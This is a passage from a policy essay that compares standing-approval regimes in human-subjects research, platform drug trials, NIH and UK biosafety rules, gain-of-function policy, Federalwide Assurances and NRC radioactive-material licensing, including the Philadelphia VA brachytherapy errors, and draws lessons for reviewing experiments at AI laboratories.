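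The IRB ruled the protocol exempt after 110 days. During that time, the group met weekly, met with IRB staff four times and made three major revisions, with a postdoctoral researcher doing a significant share of the work. Six new studies began immediately after the ruling. A separate application at the same institution takes more than six weeks on average.

Adding up the waits for separate reviews somewhat overstates the time an umbrella protocol saves, because applications can be pending at the same time. Six waits of six weeks total 252 days, and by that count the umbrella is faster from the third study on. But if the researchers had had all six studies ready on the first day and filed them separately, the IRB would probably have approved most of them within about eight weeks, roughly half the time the umbrella took. The umbrella's real savings come from eliminating paperwork for each study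 and letting later studies start the day someone thinks of them. Simister and colleagues don't count the hours of work under either approach.

This is also one department's account of its own protocol, with no comparison group, and the six-week average may include studies that were harder to review than these. More seriously, Simister and colleagues do not report whether any of the six studies went beyond the approved terms, or whether a reviewer would have changed anything in them. Their case is decent evidence that an umbrella protocol speeds up later work, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such a protocol protects patients equally well. They acknowledge that institutions with fewer resources may struggle to run one, and that a single protocol may overlook features specific to an individual study.

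The approved hypothesis is very broad, covering "future studies that have not yet been determined" on questions from the choice between surgery and other treatment to the cost of care. The department is now developing an umbrella for all observational research in every orthopedic subspecialty. Stanford would turn this down because it applies one method to many topics. It may be fine here, since the main risk of a chart review is a leak of private information, and that risk is much the same for knee studies as for hip studies.

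### Platform trials

Drug trials are a harder test, because a bad treatment can kill people and each drug carries different risks. A platform trial tests several treatments for one disease under a shared protocol, and researchers add and drop treatments as they learn more. REMAP-CAP, one of the largest, studies severe pneumonia in intensive care. It has recruited more than 13,000 patients at over 300 hospitals, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*.

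REMAP-CAP's *Core Protocol Version 2* (2017), which later versions have replaced, sets out who can join, how the trial assigns patients to treatments, and how researchers will analyze the results and manage safety. The treatments themselves are in separate appendices, one for each "domain", or category of treatment. The investigators submit every new treatment for ethical review before they test it, and make a separate ethics application for each change to an appendix. Reviewers therefore approve the shared template once and then review whatever differs between studies.

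*This is a platform alteration* (Schiavone, Bathia and colleagues, 2019) describes the start of FOCUS4, a British platform trial in bowel cancer. The medicines regulator accepted that treatments could be added under one authorization but wanted a full submission for each. The ethics committee at first rejected the application because of its modular structure, so the team had to reorganize it to make clear that FOCUS4 was a single protocol.

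How much time a template saves depends largely on who reviews it. Van Hout, Mouncey and colleagues (2025), in *Hurdles for the Delivery of Multinational Randomized Clinical Trials*, timed 232 approvals of REMAP-CAP appendices across Europe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the median approval time was 8 days in the United Kingdom and 115 days elsewhere. French reviewers approved one appendix, on corticosteroids, in 6 days. Italian authorities took 642 days to approve the same document because they first rejected it and later approved it unchanged.

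van Hout and colleagues add that the appendices changed little or not at all, even where review was slow. It is tempting to conclude that the slow reviews achieved nothing. They may have achieved little, but researchers who know that a committee will read their plan are likely to write a more careful one, and a count of revisions can't measure that.

The RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments moved faster still. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that the investigators began drafting the protocol on March 9, 2020, submitted it on March 13 and enrolled the first patient on March 19. Adding a treatment could be even quicker. The Health Research Authority received a complete application for the trial's thirteenth substantial amendment on January 26, 2021, according to its *Amendment Categorisation and Implementation Information* (2021). Adams (2021),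 an approvals manager there, emailed the approval the next day. The RECOVERY trial protocol (2021) dated January 26 includes a new comparison for baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

RECOVERY also had an entry rule that made its treatments more alike. According to The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial*, a drug needed a known safety profile, some reason to think it would work, and a large enough supply. Reviewers could move quickly partly because this rule kept out the drugs that would have needed the most thought, and partly because they were working in an emergency.

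A combination of treatments can be untested even when the individual treatments are familiar. FLAIR, a British leukemia trial, opened in 2014 to test the drug ibrutinib together with rituximab. Its investigators later wanted to add ibrutinib with venetoclax, a combination that nobody had tried in this disease when planning began. *A platform trial in practice* (Howard, Hockaday and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ethics committee approved the change within two weeks, but the medicines regulator took longer because it asked for more information about the combination's safety. The patients, the disease and one of the two drugs were already in the trial, and only the combination was new. Under an umbrella approval for "ibrutinib combinations", nobody outside the trial would have had to ask whether this one was safe.

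FLAIR's new treatments opened two years after the investigators decided to go ahead, but formal review accounted for only a small part of the delay. The investigators also had to wait for early results from another trial, raise money and negotiate with two drug companies. According to the dates in *Flexible trial design in practice*, STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, took about 20 months to get from its first formal talks with a manufacturer to the launch of its first added treatment. Adding to an existing trial saved far more time at the hospitals. Schiavone and colleagues found that the original trial took five years to enroll at least one patient at each of 80 centers, while each of the first four additions passed that number of centers within three to four months. The original trial had started slowly on purpose, which exaggerates the contrast, but the hospitals clearly found it easier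 to extend a trial they already knew.

An AI laboratory could divide its work in the same way. A core document would cover security, computing limits, monitoring and who may use the models. A short appendix for each study would describe the starting model, the data and the purpose. The reviewer would then read only the two relevant pages instead of 20.

Volume is the main obstacle. van Hout and colleagues counted 44 treatments in about seven years. The agents run by Zhou and colleagues would have submitted about 920 jobs in the eight days that a British approval typically took during the pandemic. Shorter forms alone would not solve the problem. If appendices cut a full review from six hours to one in the invented laboratory with 2,000 experiments a month, reviewers would still need 2,000 hours a month, twice what the board had. A template could work there if each appendix covered a whole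 study with hundreds of runs, but the appendix would then act as an umbrella, and reviewers would again have to judge whether the runs under it were alike.

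## Biosafety registration: sorting experiments by hazard

A standing approval depends on its triggers, and American biologists have worked under written triggers since 1976, when NIH issued its first guidelines for genetic research. The guidelines are therefore a long test of the second premise, that reviewers can recognize dangerous experiments in advance by stated features. They bind any institution that takes NIH money for such research, including its privately funded projects, but not companies that take none.

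### Six levels of review

Under the guidelines, a researcher sorts each experiment into one of six levels, III-A to III-F. The names are just section numbers.

| Level | Who reviews it | When work can start | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director and the local IBC | After both approve | Making a germ resistant to a drug that doctors need against it |
| III-B | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the IBC | After both approve | Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin |
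| III-C | The IBC | After the IBC and any other regulators approve | Giving modified genetic material to a volunteer |
| III-D | The IBC | After the IBC approves | Using a modified virus to carry a gene into mice |
| III-E | The IBC, afterwards | As soon as the researcher files a registration | Growing up to two-thirds of a virus's genome in cells |
| III-F | Nobody | At once | Making short synthetic DNA that cannot copy itself |

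According to Temple University's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Guidelines*, III-B covers genes for toxins with an LD50 (the dose that kills half the animals in a test) of less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, which would be seven millionths of a gram for a 70-kilogram person. Researchers can usually look up a toxin's LD50, so two of them should agree on whether III-B applies.

Deciding whether III-A applies takes more judgment. Microbiologists routinely give bacteria drug-resistance genes so they can use the drug to kill the cells that failed to take up new DNA. III-A applies only if the microbe isn't known to acquire the resistance naturally and the resistance could make a disease harder to control. The second condition depends on which drugs doctors rely on, which varies between countries and changes over time.

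Both triggers depend on what the researcher adds, not on the method. A student who puts a gene for a fluorescent protein into a disease-causing bacterium is usually working at III-D. If the student used the same method to add a resistance gene, the experiment might move to III-A. An approval for "all fine-tuning experiments" has no trigger of this kind.

Some experiments fit more than one level. An exemption overrides III-D and III-E, but never the three levels above them. Middle Tennessee State University's guide *Experiments that are Exempt under NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists synthetic DNA that can neither replicate nor insert itself into other DNA as exempt, unless it produces one of the potent toxins. An experiment that fits none of the other levels goes into III-E, so the researcher can start it on the day of filing. This lenient default makes sense if the other levels cover nearly everything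 dangerous.

The levels are based on an older classification of germs into four risk groups. As NIH defines them, Risk Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually isn't. Laboratory containment also has four levels, called biosafety levels (BSL), which range from an ordinary bench to a sealed suite.

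An agent's risk group and containment level often have the same number, but they don't have to. Dengue virus is in Risk Group 2, and researchers may grow it at the second containment level, but NIH recommends stricter containment when they infect animals with it. The researcher makes the first risk assessment, which the committee must approve for experiments at levels III-A to III-D. NIH admits in the guidelines that "risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process".

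NIH can also require an institution that breaks the rules to get federal approval in advance for every genetic research project. This gives institutions a good reason to sort their experiments honestly, provided NIH would find out if they didn't.

### The draft policy of August 2026

The current guidelines apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They do not cover a laboratory that grows an unmodified Risk Group 3 bacterium, although other rules may. A laboratory that adds a fluorescent gene to a much less dangerous bacterium, however, needs the committee's approval. In *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a set of slides for a February listening session, NIH officials acknowledged that risk does not depend only on technique.

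The draft policy that NIH published on August 19 would cover biomedical laboratory research on biohazards in general, provided the work carries a "known or potential risk to human health". Biohazards include unmodified agents that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that spread). Genetic modification would include changes made with radiation or chemicals, or by growing a virus through many generations. Modified plants would no longer be covered.

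NIH would sort this research into three categories:

- **NIH and the committee** would both have to approve work with emerging, novel or animal-borne agents that have no risk group or recommended containment level. They would also approve initial requests to handle a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent under lighter containment, and initial requests to go below the second containment level with gene drive organisms, which carry genes designed to spread through a population.
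- **The full committee** would approve everything that the other two categories leave out, including work with unmodified Risk Group 3 and 4 agents, prions, and the toxins that federal security rules list.
- **One committee member, or a small group of members,** could approve lower-risk work, such as experiments with unmodified Risk Group 2 agents, modified Risk Group 1 agents or well-known cell lines.

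The third category, delegated review, does the most to ease review of low-risk work. NIH (2026) notes in its table of changes that the current guidelines don't permit it. A delegate could still send a troubling case to the full committee, and would have to report each approval to the committee.

The draft's top category omits the two old triggers for federal review, drug resistance and potent toxins. Under the draft, experiments go to NIH mostly because nobody has classified the agent, in which case the local committee may not decide alone. NIH counts organisms designed with the help of artificial intelligence as novel agents.

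A rule that refers anything unclassified for review partly addresses the worry about hazards missing from the list, since it catches those that are visibly unfamiliar. This works in biology because a researcher can check the standard federal safety manual and see that an organism isn't in it. The rule helps much less when a familiar organism becomes dangerous in an unfamiliar way, though under the draft a modified version of a serious pathogen would at least go to the full committee.

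The draft may not ease review of some routine work as promised. Every covered experiment would need approval before it starts, whereas III-E lets researchers file a form and start the same day. A laboratory that now waits for a monthly committee meeting would gain a lot from having a single reviewer, but one that now starts immediately would have to wait, perhaps briefly, for approval. The draft also has no list of exempt experiments like the one in III-F. Genetic work would be exempt only if it posed no potential risk to health, and a cautious administrator could interpret "potential risk" broadly enough to require review of harmless experiments.

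NIH stopped taking comments on October 19, 2026. In February it had planned to publish the final policy in the fall. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so April 2027 is the earliest it could start. The current guidelines apply until the new policy takes effect.

### What biosafety professionals asked for

ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026 and sent NIH its recommendations in March, before NIH published its draft. It proposed three tiers, with the full committee reviewing the highest-risk work and designated members reviewing moderate-risk work. For the lowest tier, which includes cloning harmless marker genes, ABSA suggested registration alone, an exemption, or a check by the biosafety officer or someone the committee names. NIH's draft is close to ABSA's proposal for the upper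 two tiers, but for the lowest it includes only the check, the most demanding of the three options.

Many survey comments were complaints about the review of routine work. One respondent said their committee's chair estimated that a designated member or the biosafety officer could handle 75% of the institution's work. Another said that researchers who use a common low-risk virus to carry genes into mice have to return to the full committee whenever they swap one gene for another. A third asked why work with rodents, which can escape, is exempt when work with zebrafish, which would die outside their heated room, is not.

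Others didn't want to give up the oversight. In one of the more popular comments, with ten likes, a respondent warned that safety staff would lose the power to enforce good practice in laboratories where people already tell them "it's just BSL-1". Another would accept lighter review of proven work but wanted every recombinant construct to stay registered, so that someone could notice patterns and investigate accidents. Keeping the registrations would avoid the problem Biber and Ruhl describe, in which an agency issues a general permit and no longer knows who is using it.

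These are free-text remarks with a handful of likes each, so they show which arguments biosafety staff make but not how many staff agree with each one. The respondent who wanted universal registration also said that the data needed to show which work is safe enough for lighter review are "dispersed and unpublished". If the respondent is right, nobody can say what share of dangerous experiments the NIH levels catch, even after 50 years.

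Under the draft policy, institutions would have to post incident reports publicly, and NIH would publish a yearly summary. That should help, although a count of accidents won't include experiments that researchers put in the wrong category if no accident followed.

### Approving the site and the experiment separately

Britain reviews genetic modification work by site and by activity. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, an organization must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, once for each site before it begins such work there. The organization then assesses each activity with microorganisms and puts it in a class from 1 to 4, according to the containment it needs.

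Class 1 work, which carries little or no risk, needs no further notification. The organization must notify HSE of each class 2 activity. The first one at a site may have to wait up to 45 days, but later ones can start once HSE acknowledges the notification. Class 3 and 4 work needs HSE's consent.

An organization can also notify HSE of a "connected programme", a set of related activities that share one notification. This resembles an umbrella protocol, but it operates inside a system that has already sorted the work by hazard. A university doesn't have to show that its class 1 experiments are related, because none of them can do much harm. It has to consider what counts as related only for the higher classes, which have far fewer experiments.

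The system is weakest at the first step, where the organization classifies its own work. HSE receives no separate notice of an activity wrongly put in class 1. Inspectors may find the mistake later, possibly after the work has ended.

The US select agent program also reviews some experiments separately from the laboratory's registration. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program, which covers several dozen of the most dangerous germs and toxins. A laboratory that wants to keep one of these agents must register the agent, the rooms, the people and the planned work. The registration lasts up to three years and lets scientists do most experiments without asking again, but they need separate approval for each "restricted experiment" on a short federal list.

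The two oldest entries on that list cover making a select agent resistant to a useful drug and cloning genes for the most potent select toxins. They are nearly the same as the III-A and III-B triggers. If NIH drops its own versions, these entries will remain, but only for select agents, which do not include the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

A case at Texas A&M University shows what can happen when reviewers approve a registration rather than each experiment. In February 2006, a researcher there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease usually found in livestock, after cleaning a chamber in which colleagues exposed mice to airborne bacteria. The researcher didn't have federal approval to work with the bacteria. The university was supposed to report the infection promptly but did so only in April 2007, after a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, requested its records.

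The CDC first stopped the university's work on that bacterium. In June 2007, it suspended all select agent research at the university after learning that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the agent that causes Q fever. Inspectors then found further violations, including work and people that the registration did not cover. In 2008, the university paid a $1 million penalty.

Suspending everything forced scientists who had broken no rule to stop work on other diseases because of what had happened in someone else's laboratory. The threat of a full suspension may encourage colleagues to watch one another, which a regulator can't easily do from Atlanta. It also gives an institution a strong financial reason not to report problems, and Texas A&M kept quiet for a year. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar incentive in their example of a company that would rather not search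 for problems, though more money is at stake here.

Reviewing each experiment might not have prevented the infection. A committee could have reviewed a sound plan for exposing mice to bacteria without asking who would clean the chamber. As in the University of Utah's audits of umbrella protocols, people worked outside their approval because nobody updated the list of names to match who was in the room.

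### Lists of agents and lists of outcomes

Regulators can also sort experiments by what they might produce, regardless of the germ used. Federal policy on research that others could misuse has moved toward this approach. The 2012 policy covered only research that used any of 15 named agents and toxins and might have one of seven listed effects. None of the 15 was a coronavirus, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people less than a decade earlier.

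The government added rules for institutions in 2014 and for potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, then combined and broadened the rules in a 2024 policy. President Trump withdrew that policy just before it was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. Its replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

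The new policy still contains a list, but of outcomes. An experiment qualifies if it could do any of the following to a biological agent or its hosts:

- make the agent more harmful
- weaken immunity or vaccines against it
- make it resist treatment or escape detection
- make it hardier or help it spread
- change which hosts or tissues it infects
- make a population more susceptible to it
- bring back an extinct or eradicated agent

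The experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. If it meets both conditions and the researcher seeks the outcome, achieves it or runs a substantial risk of it, the work is "dangerous gain-of-function research" and cannot receive federal funding. If the outcome is only a realistic possibility, a new independent federal body must review the project first. Experts must expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", so a far-fetched scenario doesn't count.

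The second condition largely determines which experiments qualify, because the government's definition of a biological agent is broad enough to include a mold that spoils food, and biologists constantly change the properties of microbes. Whether one of those changes could harm society is a matter of judgment. In Kaplow's terms, the new test is closer to a standard than the list of 15 agents, which was close to a rule.

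The researcher makes this judgment first, in a signed statement with each funding proposal, and an official at the institution certifies it. The federal body may audit up to 25% of the statements that report no danger, but the policy sets no minimum. By comparison, the board in the invented laboratory had time to check about 2% of the experiments that tripped no trigger.

Approval doesn't end the researcher's duty to watch for hazards. Anyone whose project turns out to meet the definition must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognize the danger can lose current funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties usefully discourage researchers from ignoring hazards, but they also give researchers a reason to report anything remotely doubtful.

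### Too broad, or too late

Officials and scientists disagree about how clear the new test is. ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, calls it a "single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Other specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry about preparedness for future outbreaks.

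Some evidence comes from projects that NIH paused in 2025 under an executive order with much the same wording. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 were paused, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that the pause also included antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. The antibody studies look like false alarms. The tuberculosis projects are harder to judge from a count, because the disease kills more than a million people a year and an experiment that made it resistant to another drug would be the kind reviewers should stop.

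These delays can last months. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue that guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so it is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

People who have to apply such policies had similar complaints about the 2024 version. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) records two days of discussion in October 2024 among 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant said that university scientists alter the host range of fairly ordinary microbes "all the time", and that reviewing every such change to the *E. coli* on campus would be a lot of work. Altering host range is also on the July 2026 list. Participants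 repeatedly asked for worked examples of research that had caused concern, so they could explain to scientists what they were looking for.

The workshop was small, and the organizers invited the participants, most of whom would have had to do the extra work. But the participants didn't simply ask for a list instead. One participant argued that a list of agents would give people guidance but then "backfire", because researchers would treat everything not on it as acceptable. Gillum and colleagues found no obvious solution to this problem among the participants.

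The choice between a broad test and a short list depends on whether missed hazards or false alarms do more harm. A broad test catches more of the dangerous experiments that nobody thought to list, but it also raises more false alarms, which took up most of the reviewers' time in the invented laboratory. A short list is easy to apply, but it can omit known hazards, as the 2012 policy did when it left out an entire family of viruses that had already caused an epidemic.

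Reviewers can combine the two approaches by listing the known dangers as precisely as possible, listing the work that is known to be safe, and sending whatever is on neither list to a person. NIH's draft policy does roughly this. The local committee reviews most of the unlisted work, and NIH reviews the agents that nobody has classified. The amount of human review depends on how much work is on neither list. In microbiology, that share is fairly small because most daily work uses organisms that people have handled for decades.

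### What AI lacks

The second premise holds reasonably well in biology for dangers that people already understand, because biologists agreed on risk groups and containment levels before they wrote most of the triggers. A trigger such as "any work with a Risk Group 4 virus" is short, but it relies on a shared catalog and extensive experience with disease.

AI reviewers have no catalog like this. Some developers define risk levels for their own models, but the field doesn't share those levels as biologists share risk groups. A known bacterial strain is also much the same in any lab, whereas each new model is different, and its developers may discover some of its abilities only after training it. Most AI work would therefore fall into NIH's top category, with the unclassified agents. A rule that sends everything unclassified to the regulator would then require the full case review that standing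 approval is meant to avoid.

Britain classifies activities by how much containment they need, and a biosafety committee can assign a riskier organism to a more secure laboratory. AI laboratories can restrict access to a model and disconnect it from the internet, but they also lack agreed containment levels that a reviewer could use to judge which precautions are enough for which model.

Biosafety rules also leave a gap for AI work on biology. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes a plan to make the agent. The White House is to set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

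This weakens the analogy, but part of it still holds. Biologists had no record of accidents with recombinant organisms in 1976 either. NIH began with strict containment and relaxed it over the following years as experience accumulated. It could borrow an existing classification of natural germs. The usual method is still to start from the risk of the parent organism and adjust for what the researcher has changed. A reviewer of AI research could assess a fine-tuned model in the same way, if someone had already assessed the starting model.

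Parts of the sorting method also work without a catalog. Reviewers in any field can decide that a severe trigger overrides an exemption, choose in advance how to handle unlisted work, and require case review of everything from a laboratory that has misfiled its experiments. The classes are much harder to copy, because a biosafety officer can usually look up an unfamiliar bacterium, while an AI reviewer has to test a new model. Some of those tests, such as training the model to show the worst it can do, are experiments that someone ought to review first.

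## Institutional assurances: trusting an organization to review itself

A regulator who can't sort experiments by hazard can approve the organization that runs them and leave the sorting to its staff. This relies heavily on the third premise, that the holder of a standing approval applies the approval's limits competently and honestly. US regulators have trusted institutions in this way for decades in research on people and in work with radioactive materials. From 2017 to 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried the same approach with medical software companies.

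### What the institution promises

The Federalwide Assurance (FWA) is the only institutional assurance that OHRP now accepts. An institution needs one if it is "engaged" in nonexempt human-subjects research that HHS conducts or supports. HHS generally counts an institution as engaged if its employees, students or other agents collect data by interacting with participants, obtain identifiable private information about them, or ask for their consent. An institution that receives the grant directly usually counts too, even if people from elsewhere do all the work with participants. A company that studies its own users at its own expense doesn't need an FWA.

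A senior official, usually a university president, chief executive or someone similar, signs the assurance for the institution. In the current form, OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, the official promises that the institution will follow the Common Rule in federally supported research and will use only registered IRBs. The official also acknowledges that a false statement could invalidate the assurance. HHS wants someone with enough authority to take administrative or legal action if something goes wrong, and recommends against choosing an IRB member.

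OHRP checks very little before it accepts an institution's assurance. The form must be complete, the right person must have signed it, and any IRB it names must be registered. HHS says approval means that the institution has submitted the documents that make up a commitment to follow the rules, not that OHRP has found it to be following them.

The government's budget for reviewing assurances allows only a light check. In the supporting statement for OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, officials counted 12,533 active assurances in February 2025. They expected about 13,000 filings a year and estimated that reviewing them would cost the government $400,000, or about $31 each. At the hourly wage they assumed for the people who fill in the form, $31 pays for a little over half an hour, which is enough time to check a name and a signature but not to find out whether a university's IRB reads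 the protocols it approves.

The assurance only moves the decision to start a study to the institution's own committee, which continues to review protocols. It would be alarming if it let anyone start a study without that review. An AI company that made a similar promise to a regulator, then used it as a reason to stop reviewing its studies, would be copying the assurance without the committee review that accompanies it.

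### From one project to a whole institution

The US Public Health Service began asking institutions for assurances in 1966. By the 1990s there were two main kinds. Large research universities could negotiate a multiple project assurance, which covered all their studies supported by the Department of Health and Human Services for several years. Small organizations usually had to file a single project assurance for every grant, contract or cooperative agreement that involved people. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) introduced the Federalwide Assurance (FWA) at the end of 2000 and phased out the older kinds over the next few years.

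The change helped small organizations most. A company with three grants used to file three assurances and now files one. Biber and Ruhl made the same argument for general permits.

The older system treated experienced and inexperienced institutions differently. A clinic running its first federally funded study had to deal with federal officials about that study, while a university with hundreds of studies had a broader approval. Now both sign the same form. A regulator of AI research might prefer the older arrangement, in which an organization would have to show some competence with individual projects before getting an approval that covers all of them.

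### What changed in March 2026

OHRP shortened the form in March 2026, partly to match changes to the Common Rule that took effect in 2019. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) lists four planned changes. Institutions no longer supply a statement of ethical principles or name the IRBs they use, and foreign institutions no longer list the procedural standards they follow. The form also no longer has a box that US institutions could check to apply the federal rules to all their nonexempt research on people, whoever funded it.

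Removing the box matters more than the other three changes. When an institution checked it, OHRP could investigate that institution's studies even if they received no federal money. An institution can still apply the rules to those studies as its own policy, but OHRP no longer oversees them. One commenter warned that the change would affect how protections apply in some states, such as Virginia. OHRP replied that it had delayed the change to give institutions time to work with their state legislatures.

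The box was an interesting precedent for AI companies, which pay for most of their own research, because it let an organization volunteer for federal oversight of privately funded work under existing rules. The government has now withdrawn that option in the field where it had the most experience offering it.

OHRP also shortened the list of promises. The 2017 *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* required an institution to have written procedures for reporting unexpected problems and serious violations, and to give its IRBs enough staff and meeting space. The revised draft, *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025), leaves out both requirements. The Common Rule still imposes these duties, but the official who signs no longer sees them in the terms.

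The warning about renewal is milder too. OHRP used to warn institutions that it might restrict, suspend or terminate their assurance if they failed to renew. Now it warns that continuing covered research after failing to renew "may constitute noncompliance". OHRP expects the new form to take 20 minutes instead of 30. Saving a university ten minutes every few years hardly justifies giving up any oversight.

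Renewal does little to test the third premise. It helps OHRP clear out old records and keep contact details current, but nobody has to report how the institution's research has changed or how well its IRB has worked. Inspections could provide this information, but they are rare. The US has about 2,300 IRBs, and in 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that OHRP made only a handful of routine inspections a year.

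### Committees that approve radioactive materials

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) delegates more than OHRP does, but requires more from an organization before doing so. Under an ordinary license, a hospital or laboratory needs NRC approval before adding certain users or uses of radioactive material. Under a broad-scope license, the organization's radiation safety committee can approve many of them.

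Applicants for the widest version, called Type A, must already have carried out "a reasonable number of activities" with radioactive material, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. They also need a committee that includes a radiation safety officer, a representative of management, and people trained to use the material safely. Each proposed use needs a safety evaluation that considers the equipment, the user's training and the procedures. The committee must approve and record the evaluation before anyone uses the material.

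A standing approval for an AI laboratory might look similar, with a track record, a named committee and a written decision on each new use. According to the NRC's *Department of Veterans Affairs Lessons-Learned Task Group Final Report* (2010), inspectors of broad-scope licensees normally review how well the committee oversees the work, and look at individual procedures only if they suspect a problem.

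A master materials license goes further by covering a whole federal department, which issues permits to its own sites, inspects them and takes enforcement action. The NRC gave the first to the Air Force in 1985 and the second to the Navy in 1987. One attraction was that the NRC would need fewer staff.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) applied for the license in 1996, and the NRC found so many weaknesses in its central program that approval took more than six years. In 2001 a review team rated the department satisfactory on all six of its measures. Two NRC reviewers still objected in March 2002, because the VA had run a central program for only about two years and the NRC's guidance called for five. They wanted to start with the lower-risk sites, and warned that if the department couldn't manage the license, the NRC would lose the staff time it had hoped to save. The Commission issued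 the full license with two years of extra oversight, and 115 separate licenses moved to the VA in March 2003.

### Ninety-seven errors in 116 treatments

One of the 115 sites was the veterans' hospital in Philadelphia, which had begun treating prostate cancer with radioactive implants in February 2002. Doctors insert dozens of tiny radioactive seeds, which stay in the patient permanently. If they put the seeds in the wrong place, the tumor gets too little radiation and healthy organs may get too much. This was ordinary medical care, not research, but the hospital's committee had the kind of authority that a standing approval gives.

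The hospital had performed 116 of these procedures by the time the program stopped in June 2008. The VA eventually reported 97 of them as "medical events", the NRC's term for a dose that is wrong by more than set limits. In the first 92 reports, 57 patients received less than 80% of the prescribed dose to the prostate, and 35 cases involved too much radiation to other tissue (NRC, 2009).

These errors continued for more than six years, although people with the authority to stop them had several opportunities to notice.

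| Date | What happened | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | A routine NRC inspection fell due | The NRC had just changed its schedule, and put the visit off for a year |
| February 2003 | A doctor put 40 of 74 seeds in a patient's bladder | The NRC inspected and decided that this was not a medical event |
| August 2003 | The NRC made a routine inspection | It found no violations |
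| October 2005 | A doctor put 45 of 90 seeds in another patient's bladder | VA inspectors followed the NRC's 2003 decision |
| September and December 2007 | The safety committee learned that staff had fallen behind on checking doses | It took no action |
| January 2008 | The VA inspected the hospital | It found two minor violations |

A different kind of error finally exposed the problem. In May 2008, doctors implanted seeds of the wrong strength because the order didn't match the treatment plan. The mistake was discovered seven days after the implant, according to VA OIG, the department's inspector general. The VA then asked the hospital to check another 10 to 20 cases for the same mistake. Staff found no more seeds of the wrong strength, but they found many patients who had received the wrong dose because the seeds were in the wrong place. The NRC's task group thought routine inspections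 might never have uncovered these cases.

### Why nobody noticed

The trigger for reporting in the 2003 case had a flaw. The NRC defined a medical event partly by comparing the dose the patient received with the dose in the doctor's written order. After removing the 40 seeds from the patient's bladder, the doctor changed the order to match the 34 that remained, which the rules allowed. NRC staff and lawyers then spent months considering whether the change meant there had been no underdose, but didn't ask where the other 34 seeds were. Years later, it turned out that the patient's rectum had received too much radiation after this implant and a second one to correct it.

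AI reviewers could easily create the same flaw. Suppose a laboratory must report any experiment that goes beyond its written plan, but its researchers can edit the plan while the experiment is running. If they changed the plan to match a worrying result, the laboratory would no longer have to report it. The laboratory should keep the original plan and compare the results with that.

Each reviewer also relied on an earlier one. The VA's inspector in 2005 was not very familiar with the procedure and reasoned that, since the NRC had not counted the 2003 case as a medical event, this one wasn't either. An NRC inspector observed the inspection and found no major deficiencies in the VA inspector's work. For most of 2007, a computer problem at the hospital prevented staff from calculating the doses patients had received, but doctors continued to perform implants. The hospital's own quarterly audits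 that year reported full compliance with the rules on written orders.

In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2010), the NRC blames a culture in which people didn't challenge poor decisions, and in which both employees and contractors assumed that safety was someone else's job. The first problem is a failure of honesty or courage, but the second can happen among decent people who trust their colleagues. An extra layer of review may even make the second problem worse by giving everyone one more person to rely on.

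Checking a few treatments would have worked much better. If an inspector had picked two of the 116 cases at random and had someone calculate the doses properly, the chance of finding at least one medical event would have been about 97%. Inspections were instead becoming less thorough. The NRC's record of the 2001 inspection was about 14 pages long. By August 2003, inspectors were using a one-page form with half a page for notes, and they no longer had to look further into a hospital's paperwork if they saw no problems.

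Random checks work well here only because the errors were common. In the invented laboratory, 20 of 2,000 monthly experiments are dangerous, and an inspector would have to read about 280 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A regulator can use inspections to learn with fairly little effort whether an organization is generally incompetent, but they are a poor way to find a rare dangerous experiment at a competent one.

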